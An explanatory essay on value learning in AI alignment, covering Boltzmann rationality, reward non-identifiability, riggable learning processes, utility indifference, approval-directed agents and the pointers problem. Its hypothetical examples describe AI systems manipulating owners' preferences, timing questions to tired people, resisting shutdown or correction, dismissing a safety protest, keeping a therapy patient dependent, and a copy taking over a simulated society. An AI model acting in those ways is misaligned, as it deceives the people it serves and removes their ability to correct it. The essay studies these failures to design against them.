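A common choice is the Boltzmann rule, under which people usually choose what they value most but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that a person chooses option a is proportional to

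exp(λ × value of a)

where λ measures how reliably they choose well. Suppose the owner values roses at 1 more than beans. The rule then gives a 50% chance of their asking for roses if λ is 0, 73% if λ is 1, and 99.3% if λ is 5. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this setting, the robot did best at intermediate values. At 0 it learned nothing from behaviour, while at very high values it expected people with many different preferences to act identically.

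The rule gives wrong results when the AI has tampered with the evidence. Suppose the owner wants beans but says "roses" at 3 a.m. to end the AI's interrogation. With λ at 5, an AI that began at even odds becomes 99.3% confident that the owner wants roses. If it treats a second exhausted "roses" as independent evidence, its confidence rises to 99.995%. It then plants roses, even though it did not set out to fake the answer. A rule that took the owner's exhaustion into account would have left the AI's confidence near 50%.

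An AI can also make the opposite mistake, disregarding a correct answer because its rule wrongly implies that the owner is confused. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests combining direct learning with agents that ignore future changes to their goals. If the AI plans as though its learning process will never change, it has no reason to stop people from replacing that process, even with a fixed reward function. This makes a bad rule easier to correct once someone notices it, but designers still need to find a good rule.

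### One poker hand and two opposite preferences

Watching people for longer would not reveal the right rule. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Even if an AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, it still has to work out which p and R produce that behaviour.

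In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, and she decides to call. Suppose that calling is worth 100 to someone who wants to win money, and folding is worth 0. Two opposite accounts of Alice fit her choice:

| Account of Alice | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | How she chooses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
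| Rational, wants to win money | 100 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Call |
| Anti-rational, wants to lose money | −100 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Call |

Watching Alice play more hands can't distinguish these accounts, because reversing both the reward and the planner always leaves the behaviour unchanged. An AI that believed the second account would help Alice lose. An AI that thought both equally likely would have no reason to help her, because the two possible rewards would cancel and every plan would have a value of zero (for stakes of 100, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0).

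This ambiguity is worse than the everyday kind. Alice might instead be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. In that case, she would call if his confident play convinced her that he had the tens. Someone could test this by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but only if they assume that she acts sensibly on what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The planner can ignore the reward and just produce the behaviour. Drawing on earlier work, they add that whatever an AI then does, under some reward function it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

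### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward together. This measure does not favour the rational Alice over the anti-rational one, because "take the lowest" is about as short as "take the highest", and putting a minus sign in front of a reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length.

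The simplest accounts of all are useless:

- Alice wants nothing, and just does what she does.
- Alice wants, at every moment, to do exactly what she is doing.
- Alice wants to avoid exactly what she is doing, and always picks what she wants least.

Each of these needs only a description of Alice's behaviour and a few extra instructions. A sensible account must also include how much each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment, for example, thinking about digits from their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that this detail makes the sensible account longer.

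Suppose a useless account adds 10 bits to the description of Alice's behaviour and a sensible one adds 50. Each extra bit halves the starting probability, so the sensible account starts about a trillion times less likely. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so watching Alice can't change those odds.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the account on which Alice wants nothing. Asking only for a simple reward or only for a simple planner does not help either, because the useless accounts include some with simple rewards and some with simple planners. Someone could invent a programming language in which the sensible account is very short, but they would need to know the sensible account first.

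People nevertheless judge one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. An AI would need such assumptions too. Choosing them is difficult because judgements about rationality differ between cultures, and what people say they value can change with the order of the questions.

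One alternative is to look inside the person. If Alice were a program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above one half, she would be playing for money. If she estimated that chance from Bob's manner and called when it was below one half, she would be trying to let him win. But this interpretation assumes that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and the parts of a brain have no labels.

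### Telling ends from means

Even if we assume that people are sensible, another ambiguity remains. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) imagine a different Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook more of them. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

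Marklund and colleagues separate the reward r of a situation, which is how good it is in itself, from its value V*, which also counts the good that will follow from it. An assistant that confuses them learns a mixture equivalent to

(1 − β) r + β V*

where β is the degree of confusion, from just above 0 to 1. One might expect a small β to do little harm, since the assistant would only be getting some extra reward for making progress.

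A garden can illustrate their counterexample. The owner dislikes digging, which scores −1 a day, and loves the one day when the flowers open, which scores 100. The garden then lies dormant for an average of 98 days before it needs digging again. Tending it properly scores (100 − 1) / 100 = 0.99 a day. If the AI has learned to give digging a score of 5, a twentieth of the score for flowers, then by its measure tending the garden properly scores (100 + 5) / 100 = 1.05 a day, while digging every day scores 5. The AI therefore digs forever, no flowers open, and the owner gets −1 a day, the worst possible average.

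Marklund and colleagues prove that, in examples like this, even a slight confusion leads to the worst outcome if the goal is rewarding enough and the wait for another chance is long enough. They also show how the confusion can arise. A common way to learn rewards is to have people compare short sequences of events and to assume that they judge only the reward within each sequence. If people also consider what will happen afterwards, and each comparison covers a single step, this method produces V* instead of r, even with unlimited data. In the garden, an AI that had learned V* would dig forever if the flowers were worth more than about 1.01.

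The theorems about the worst outcome cover only this three-state example, but agents have behaved similarly in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where they have to cross a ladder to reach a key. Agents trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the function rewarded them for being close to success. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist behaving the same way with a patient who washes their hands compulsively. It keeps asking the patient to resist washing for one minute and never moves on to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave and provide no more reward.

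### Predicting values nobody has shown

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes that AIs should learn why people value things as well as how much. This would also help with values that people have never had occasion to show. Most of us have never run away from a scorpion in our bedroom, yet anyone can guess that we would not want one there, because it would threaten our health.

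The proposal calculates the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_x Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, according to the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some other outcome x.

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0. She believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her, even if she gets nothing from the injection itself. If she thought she was already immune, the vaccine would be worth nothing to her. An AI that sees Miriam get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and use that to predict what she would think of a new flu drug. A method that recorded only a reward for being vaccinated could not make that prediction.

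All this assumes that Miriam's values fit together rationally, given what she believes. An anti-rational Miriam who wanted the flu and always chose the worst way to get it would also have the injection. De Font-Reaulx's assumption is therefore one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an AI needs. It is plausible, and de Font-Reaulx supports it with neuroscience research suggesting that brains calculate expected value. Someone still has to decide which quantity in the brain counts as value, just as they had to decide what the variables in Alice's program meant.

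The formula also relies on the person's beliefs, which may be false. Suppose a smoker values the pleasure of smoking at 5 and thinks the expected harm to their health is 1, when by their own standards it is 50. The formula gives smoking a value of 4 under the smoker's beliefs, and −45 if the AI substitutes accurate ones. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the AI should give people what they want now or what they would want if they knew the facts.

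## Fixing the time and circumstances in which values are read

Direct learning removes the AI's reason to fake evidence about what people want, but it assumes that the AI can't change what they want. Suppose a garden's owner loves roses, and the best roses the AI can grow score 6 out of 10, but it can easily lay gravel perfectly. If the AI spends the winter praising gravel gardens, the owner may come to love them and sincerely ask for one in spring. That request is accurate evidence of what the owner now wants, and if V refers to what the owner wants in spring, the AI scores 10 by laying gravel.

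This is Demski's hard problem of wireheading. According to Demski's essay *The Pointers Problem*, it would remain even if designers could make the AI learn human values, because the AI would have to act while still unsure what those values were.

Most proposed answers make V refer to what people want at a particular time, or would want in particular circumstances, so that the AI's persuasion comes too late or doesn't count.

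### Learners with a stake in the lesson

An AI that learns its goal while acting already has some idea of that goal, and this can affect how it learns the rest. Armstrong called this problem "motivated value selection" in 2015. Without threatening or bribing anyone, the AI could ask its questions when people are tired, or choose examples that lead to the answer it prefers. For example, people tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train onto someone and to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An AI that generalises from simple examples could pick whichever case suits it.

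Armstrong uses the agent that can either make one cake or cause three deaths, and is evenly split about which is right, to show how hard this is to avoid. Suppose the agent doesn't know what its programmer will say and judges its later actions by its present values. If it asks, it expects to make one cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half. Each cake or death is worth 0.5 to it now, so asking scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. Causing three deaths without asking scores 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

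If the agent instead judges its later actions by the values it will have then, asking scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. It therefore asks, unlike the first agent, which avoids learning. But it would score 3 if it could make sure the programmer said "death", so it has a reason to control what it learns.

### Asking one parent or the other

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would protect a learning process from the agent. In its example, a child who will become either a banker or a doctor asks one parent which is right, and the parent's answer decides it. Banking is easier, so the child scores 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

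| What the child believes beforehand | What the choice of parent affects | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | The career, if the parents disagree, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The career | Riggable |

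A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the full record of the agent's actions and observations, and μ is an environment, meaning a complete account of how the world would respond to anything the agent did. The agent's actions appear only in h, where they help to show which environment it is in.

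A process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does changes the average result it expects from learning. This is essentially the condition that *Cake, or death!* placed on V. An agent whose process is riggable may make choices that are worse by every standard it is considering. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point in either career, the child in the last row still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point that the father's answer would bring. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice.

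An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a switch that changes the goal to making its own side lose. Whether or not it presses the switch, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. The agent presses the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

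Armstrong's 2015 paper contains a stronger condition that rules this out. For every fact h, as well as every action a and utility function U, the agent must expect

E[P(V(U)) | h, a] = P(V(U) | h)

Let h be the fact that the coin lands heads, which gives the agent white. Pressing the switch changes the probability that white should win from 1 to 0, so it breaks the condition. Armstrong did not know how to design an agent that satisfies this condition in general, and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

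### People at switch-on and people now

V could refer to what people wanted just before they switched the AI on. The AI can't alter those past wishes, and its goal stays fixed, as it does when V refers to the text of a letter when it was sealed. But people's wishes will change. According to *The Pointers Problem*, the AI might then manipulate people, or stop them from shutting it down, for the sake of what they used to want.

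Demski adds that a correctly working AI would do this only if the earlier selves would have endorsed it. This is some comfort, since most people would like to be able to change their minds, and the AI would serve that wish too. But if the AI misreads the wish, it may treat the owner's complaints ten years later as the sort of change that the younger owner wanted it to resist.

Alternatively, V could refer to what people want at the present moment, and update as that changes. The AI can't gain by changing the owner's mind, because the change would come after the moment that counts. But its goal keeps changing, so it may dig a pond in May and fill it in again in June. Demski thinks this may be the best anyone can do, since the AI is only as inconsistent as its owner.

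If the AI accounts for such changes in its plans, like the agent that avoided the user in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it may also keep the owner away from anything that would make them stop liking ponds.

Demski also points out that the idea fails if time travel is possible, because the AI could then go back and change what people want now. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that the proposal doesn't make the AI averse to manipulating people. The AI refrains only because it can't influence the past, and if it thought it might find a way to do so, it could put a lot of resources into looking for one.

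### What people would have said

V can also refer to something that never happens. For example, Armstrong and colleagues suggest telling the AI to maximise whatever reward function someone would have put in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI could still put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

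Designers can fix the circumstances in which values are read for any learning process. They choose a default policy, which is a fixed way for the agent to behave, and the right reward function is whatever the process would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy. The agent only has to work out what that conclusion would have been, without actually following the policy.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where the agent can pick up money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is nearer than the mother, but the default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the right career is the one she would name. A standard agent learns from whichever parent it asks first, and stays evenly split between the two careers if it asks neither.

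| What the parents would say | Standard agent's own estimate of its score | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but has to walk over and ask her before the answer counts. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it asks neither and takes the money, which is worth 5 to it because half of its goal is still to be a banker. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, although he may disagree with the mother.

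The counterfactual agent does well because the researchers decided in advance that the mother's answer was right. If she was wrong and the father knew better, nothing he said would make a difference. An AI could disregard real corrections in the same way. Suppose the owner sees the AI's half-built pond and realises that a toddler could drown in it. If nobody had turned the AI on, there would have been no pond and the owner would never have had this thought. The AI can therefore treat the owner's protest as irrelevant, unless it reveals something the owner would have written anyway.

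Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to settle a great deal beforehand, and they also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" for the AI.

### A rating after long thought

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed that a person should judge the AI's actions instead of their outcomes. The approval-directed agent in *Abstract approval-direction* picks whichever action its operator would consider best "upon reflection". The operator doesn't have to rate anything, because the AI predicts the rating. A plan to manipulate the operator would probably get a low rating.

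The AI's choice depends on how the operator would rate each action. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 99% chance that a weedkiller is harmless and a 1% chance that it will kill an old oak, and expects the operator to know which is true. If the operator would give 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, spraying has an expected rating of 0.99 and leaving the weeds has 0.01, so the AI sprays. The operator should let the ratings reflect the stakes. A few weeds matter so little compared with an oak that leaving them might get 0.999 even when spraying is harmless. Its expected rating would then be 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.99901, which is higher than 0.99, so the AI would leave the weeds alone.

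This approach misses good plans that the operator couldn't recognise, and it needs formal definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". An hour of reflection at a desk is close to ordinary life, but a century of it might produce someone with quite different concerns.

David Lindner described a more practical relative of this idea, a training method called MONA, on the podcast AXRP (2025). At each step, the model gets one reward for immediate results and another for how much sense people think the action makes in the long term. The model learns to maximise the sum of the two at that step. Training therefore doesn't reward it for using one step to influence its ratings at later ones, but a single action could still mislead the person rating it.

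Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, took the idea of reflection much further. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains the proposal as a mathematical model of one human brain in an environment where it would spend centuries thinking about what is good. The right utility function is whatever that brain would come up with. Similarly, n can be defined precisely as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), and mathematicians can estimate it even though nobody could count that far. The AI would likewise have to estimate the brain's conclusion, and it seems no more able to change that conclusion than to change the number of primes.

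Someone still has to specify the brain. One approach is to record a great deal of a person's behaviour and take the shortest computer program that reproduces it. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the shortest program may describe the universe rather than the person in particular. It might also describe some other agent that is simulating the person. Even a program that does describe the person is likely to contain small errors, which could grow over centuries of thought.

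Christiano thought the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

### Instructions from distant AIs

The AI could also take its values from superintelligent AIs that may exist in parts of the universe it can never reach. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, proposed this as a fallback in case nobody works out in time how to specify human values. The hope is that some of these AIs have values close to ours.

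In the earliest version, the AI copies whatever it thinks those AIs would build. It can only copy approximately, so it needs to know which differences matter. To us, a large human is more like a small human than like a cylinder of the same size and mass, but a crude physical measure might rate the large human as closer to the cylinder.

In a later version, our AI imagines a message appearing in front of a distant AI, describing our situation and asking for a program to run here. Our AI works out what the reply would be and acts on it. A friendly reply might be a program that carries out the considered wishes of the people who built our AI, while an unfriendly one would carry out the distant AI's own wishes.

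Bostrom's third version relies on what he calls acausal trade. Designers give the AI an extra desire that some object that takes very few resources to make, such as a particular one-megabyte file, exist in places that only distant AIs can reach. Those AIs might make the object, which Bostrom calls a "cookie", in return for some influence over our AI. The two sides never communicate, so each has to predict what the other would do.

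The arrangement could help even if everything else went wrong. Suppose designers accidentally build a paperclip maximiser that controls 10^11 galaxies, and its utility is

paperclip utility × (1 + 0.1 × the fraction of distant AIs that make a cookie)

Getting 1% of the distant AIs to make a cookie would raise its utility by 0.1%, so it would give up about 10^8 galaxies in exchange. If the distant AIs captured 1% of that gain, 1% of them had any human-friendly values, and those values had 1% of the influence within that group, people would still get about 100 galaxies. (Bostrom's figures are a billion galaxies for the trade and a thousand for people, but the formula gives a tenth of that.)

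Distance does not entirely prevent manipulation. If every superintelligence counts equally, a distant AI can gain influence by making copies of itself, so Bostrom suggests counting only those that arose independently. Even then, an AI could increase its weight by preventing others from arising. Bostrom therefore considers excluding any AI that ours could have affected, though this slightly raises the chance that no AI qualifies. The larger drawback is that people would be relying on the goodwill of minds they know nothing about.

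### Compensating the AI for a change of goal

Another approach lets people change the AI's goal and removes its reason to care whether they do. *Proper value learning through indifference*, a post by Armstrong, begins with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks the same money would do a tenth as much good at Oxfam. If someone else promises to give the foundation £9 a day if the donor switches to Oxfam, the donor neither gains nor loses by switching.

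Designers can pay an AI in utility. When its goal changes from u to v, its new utility function becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

The first expectation is how well the AI expects to do after the change, as measured by v. The second is how well it would have expected to do without the change, as measured by u. To give "without the change" a clear meaning, Armstrong sends the instruction through a random device that has a tiny probability of blocking it, such as 1 in 10^100.

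In the garden, the AI expects 6 from roses and 10 from gravel. Without compensation, it gains 4 by making the owner prefer gravel. With compensation, it expects 10 − 10 + 6 = 6 after the change, the same as it would have had anyway, so it has no reason to encourage or prevent the change. It still lays the gravel properly, because adding a constant to every outcome doesn't affect which one is best.

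A commenter on the post objected that such an AI would let a saboteur change its goal. Armstrong replied that the AI would be compensated only for changes made in a specified way, such as through certain conversations with certain people, and would resist any others. This seems right, but the designers then have to specify those conversations well, and the formula doesn't determine which changes to allow.

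Indifference also has side effects. An AI that is indifferent to whether people press a button has no reason to look after the button, and may dismantle it for parts. It also gives no weight to the goals it will have later. Even if the AI knows the owner will switch from roses to vegetables tomorrow, it will ruin the vegetable bed today for a slightly better rose.

Armstrong notes that an AI can be made to behave as if an event were impossible while still believing that it will probably happen. Demski describes a general version, probably due to Armstrong, in which the AI removes every manipulative causal path from its model before deciding. It then plans as though nothing it did could manipulate people. Demski thinks this is probably the best proposal so far, but has three objections to it.

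The first is that nobody knows how to identify the manipulative paths. Flattering the owner and telling them about the bulbs under a bare flower bed both work by talking to the owner.

The second is that the AI's goal may depend on its own starting assumptions. In an extreme case, people adopt any values the AI suggests. Suppose that before planning, the AI thinks there is a 70% chance it will recommend roses and a 30% chance it will recommend gravel. Once it has removed the path from its words to people's values, it treats people as 70% likely to want roses and 30% likely to want gravel, based entirely on its guesses about what it was going to say.

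Finally, the AI's predictions may become unrealistic. In Demski's example, the AI must not manipulate Sally, who made it. Ben is in the same room, hears the same words and is just as easy to persuade, but the AI plans as if Sally were immune to persuasion. It might give an enthusiastic talk about gravel, expecting Ben to go and order some while Sally stays to water the roses. In reality the talk persuades them both, so nobody waters the roses and they die.

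### An AI inside the society it must obey

*The Pointers Problem* defines the *very hard problem* of wireheading as the problem that remains if manipulation is possible no matter what designers do. Demski's main example is again the AI that must follow the verdict of an ideal society, when a copy of the AI could take over that society.

The copy could arise if the society's members worked out that they were in a thought experiment about real-world decisions. They might simulate the real world, including the AI, to understand those decisions better. The copy would then have to break out of the simulation to take over. The AI and its copy reason identically, so they make the same choices.

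Suppose the society would set a goal that the AI can achieve to a level of 6 if it decides freely, but the copy would set one that the AI can achieve to a level of 10 if it takes over. An AI that takes this into account does better by being the kind of AI that takes over. Christiano's simulated thinker could face the same danger, since anyone who spent centuries thinking about what the AI should do would probably want to model the AI.

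Designers could try to keep the AI out of the society's simulations, or make sure that no copy can escape. Demski accepts that such measures, or assuming that time travel is impossible, might be good enough in practice. But Demski wants to know what it means to serve someone without manipulating them when you could, and suspects that no perfect answer exists.

The AI could apply indifference here by treating the society's decision as something its own choice can't affect. It would then have no reason to take over, but it would still need to estimate what its copy would do. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the copy takes over, 30% of its estimate of the ideal society's decision comes from a society that the copy controls.

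Demski also suggests giving the AI feedback about how to think, by telling it that manipulating people is a misreading of its goal. For this to work, the AI would have to treat all feedback as imperfect evidence of what people value rather than as the final standard. Yudkowsky's external reference semantics has a similar aim, though Demski doubts that *Creating Friendly AI* contains enough to make the idea work.

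## Human values as functions of variables in a human's world-model

Fixing when and in what circumstances an AI reads people's values determines whose wishes count, but leaves open what those wishes are about. If a garden's owner wants the neighbour to be happy, "happy" has to refer to something in the world or in the AI's model of it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described this problem in a 2020 post, *The Pointers Problem*, taking the name from Demski's earlier posts. Demski then wrote the essay of the same name to clarify the problem.

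Wentworth thinks the difficulty lies in pointing an AI at human values rather than in the values themselves, since the same difficulty arises with anything a person has a concept of.

### A textbook agent in place of a person

Wentworth replaces the person with an idealised agent, so that nobody can blame the problem on human irrationality. The agent has a causal model, which is a network of variables X joined by arrows from causes to effects. It also has a utility function u(X), and it takes the action a that maximises

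E[u(X) | do(a)]

Here E is the average over everything the agent's model treats as possible, and do(a) means that the agent makes a happen rather than learns that a has happened.

Most of the variables in X are latent. They include other people and the positions of the atoms in a tree, which no video reveals. People care about one another, not about the light reaching their retinas, so u depends mostly on latent variables.

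The agent never calculates most of these variables, because its model has to fit inside its head, which is a small part of the world it models. Wentworth compares the model to a program that defines an infinite list by a rule and calculates an entry only when it is needed.

The agent can treat its utility function in the same way. Suppose u adds up the happiness of eight billion people, and the agent is deciding whether to take soup to a neighbour. The soup would raise the chance that the neighbour is happy from 0.5 to 0.7. Every other term is the same either way, so the agent can ignore the rest. A person can therefore value the happiness of strangers they never think about. In a comment on Demski's essay, Wentworth added that people probably never evaluate their values as a whole, and only compare options that differ in a few respects.

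### Being so and seeming so

Suppose you pay someone to etch your name on a plaque and attach it to a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. You would not want them to leave your name off, even though you might never find out if they did. Wentworth uses this example to show that a person may never learn the utility of what happened.

The inputs to people's values seem to be the actual state of the world, not people's estimates of it. But the inputs can't be a complete physical description either. People had values before anyone knew about quantum fields, and hardly anyone cares about particular molecules. They care about things like friends and forests, which are variables in their world-models. Some of those variables may not correspond to anything outside the model.

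Although a person's values are functions of variables in their own world-model, a variable such as a neighbour's happiness feels like a thing out in the world that they can learn about, which is why Wentworth calls such variables pointers. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world-model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth argues that without an answer, it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to learn human values, just as a program with no access to text can't learn to search text.

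Some latent variables do seem to have a counterpart. Trees occur all over the Earth, and examining one tells you something about the others. An alien with a very different model of the world could notice this too.

### A neighbour's smile

Suppose a person's model has two variables for the neighbour. H is 1 if the neighbour is happy and 0 if not, and S is 1 if the neighbour smiles. The person gives H = 1 a probability of 0.5, and thinks the neighbour smiles with probability 0.9 when happy and 0.2 when unhappy. The person's utility is H. When the person sees a smile, their estimate that the neighbour is happy rises to

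P(H = 1 | S = 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If they see no smile, it falls to about 0.11.

An AI meant to help could mend a fence that has been worrying the neighbour, which would raise the actual probability that the neighbour is happy to 0.7. Or it could point a camera at the neighbour and say "cheese", which always makes the neighbour smile. The person sees the neighbour's face but knows nothing about the fence or the camera.

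| What the AI does | Real chance that the neighbour is happy | Person's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mends the fence | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| Uses the camera | 0.5 | 0.82 |

An AI that maximises the person's estimate uses the camera. The person's own causal model shows why this is wrong. Because the camera caused the smile, the smile is not evidence of happiness, and P(H = 1 | do(S = 1)) is still 0.5. If the AI's model also contains H, the AI can aim at H directly and mend the fence.

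Now suppose the AI's model contains no H. It predicts the neighbour's smiles from whether the neighbour is rested and whether they have company.

| Neighbour's state in the AI's model | Probability | Chance of a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, with company | 0.4 | 0.975 |
| Rested, alone | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Tired, with company | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Tired, alone | 0.4 | 0.1 |

This model predicts smiles better than the person's does. The AI might look in it for the variable that behaves most like H, but both "rested" and "with company" fit perfectly. The neighbour is rested half the time, and smiles with probability 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.9 when rested and 0.2 when tired. The figures for being with company or alone are the same.

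The two candidates agree 80% of the time. They disagree if the AI gives the neighbour a good rest by turning away all their visitors, which achieves H on one reading and destroys it on the other. The person's figures don't favour either reading, and happiness may well be neither. Demski calls this an ontology mismatch, where two world-models divide the world into different things, so values stated in one are undefined in the other.

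### Hidden atrocities, unfamiliar plans and distant strangers

Wentworth traces several failures of value learning to the same source. In one example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some of these worlds include a genocide in a distant country. The AI doesn't know that this matters, so it makes no effort to show it. People rank a world low if they happen to see mass graves, probably in a picture of a news broadcast, and otherwise they don't notice the genocide. The AI concludes that people want to keep mass graves out of the news. It could achieve that by keeping reporters away, which may be easier than preventing the killing.

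A perfect model of human judgement would not fix this. Demski notes that an AI with such a model would search for worlds that look good to people, and nobody can inspect a whole world. Calling the result a failure assumes that u has a real value that differs from people's estimates, and therefore that the pointers problem has a solution.

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those. A plan to keep reporters away would then get a low rank. This resembles the proposal to judge plans by what a person thinks of them now, and it amounts to maximising E[u(X) | do(a)] under the person's model, which is the only model in which u has a meaning. It would work for people who could calculate every consequence of an action using an accurate model that included the action. Wentworth points out that real people meet none of these three conditions. A medieval farmer asked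 to rank "edit the wheat's genes" would have had no idea what the words referred to. It is also unclear what accuracy means here. A model is normally accurate if it predicts observations well, but the person's model could do that and still be wrong about the latent variables they care about.

Watching what people do has a different limitation. Suppose a person's utility is

u = H_neighbour + w × H_stranger

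and none of their actions affects the stranger. They will make the same choices whether w is 1, 0 or −1, so their behaviour can't reveal whether they wish the stranger well. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity arose because an AI doesn't know how rational people are, but this one remains even if the AI knows that the person is perfectly rational. It matters because an AI may be able to affect people whom its user can't.

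Demski similarly points out that Leonard Savage's theorem, one of those that recover an agent's utility function from its choices, requires the agent to rank every possible way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. One such option would keep you dry if it rains and soak you if it doesn't. Nobody ever faces most of these choices, and many of them make no sense.

### When the person's model is wrong

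Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had warned that an AI treats people's values as a latent variable in its own model, so flaws in that model could make it infer the wrong values. Wentworth thinks the problem is worse, because the inputs to people's values are latent variables in people's own models, and AI designers can't choose those.

A patient who believes that illness is an imbalance of the four humours might want an AI doctor to restore the balance. If the AI plans with the patient's model, it will bleed the patient, who will get worse. If it plans with modern medicine, it will make good predictions, but its model will contain nothing that corresponds to the balance of the humours.

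Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what a human evaluator believes about an AI's behaviour to interpret their feedback better. In the smile example, an AI that knew the person hadn't seen the camera could discount their pleasure at the smile. This should help when people are wrong about something the AI also represents, such as whether there was a camera, but it is less clear how it would help with the humours.

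Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested a partial solution in a review of *The Pointers Problem*. Because people learn, a person's world-model is better understood as a set of starting beliefs that allow for many possible worlds. Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should adopt these beliefs as well as the person's utility function, so that using the AI makes sense from the person's point of view.

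Kosoy argues that an AI that starts with a person's beliefs can still do better than the person, because it can observe and do different things and can use a computer to consider more hypotheses. An AI doctor could begin with the patient's beliefs, add the results of modern medical research, and conclude that there are no humours. But it would still have to know what the patient would want if there are none. Kosoy acknowledges that someone must explain how a utility function applies to every world the person might live in.

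### Ghosts

Wentworth's example of this difficulty is someone who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

It is tempting to answer that the AI need not do anything, since no ghosts are unhappy. Demski therefore makes the example harder. Suppose you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and this is how you justify honesty, diligence and not murdering your relatives. Even then, an AI could help you if it could work out how your values would change when you learned the truth. So Demski adds that you wouldn't trust your own reaction. You might respond in any of these ways:

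- You stop mentioning ghosts but keep your other values as they were.
- You give up everything you had justified by ghosts, and are left with such things as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing.
- You try to work out which values you would have had anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

An AI might correctly predict that you would give up on honesty. But you wouldn't want it to treat that prediction as your true values, because you would want to think carefully first, and perhaps be wiser than you are. Demski considers this need for philosophical help the essence of the ontology mismatch problem. *the pointers problem distilled*, a short summary of the two posts, adds that although people want to know when they are mistaken about reality, they don't want an AI to manipulate them into changing their values for the wrong reasons.

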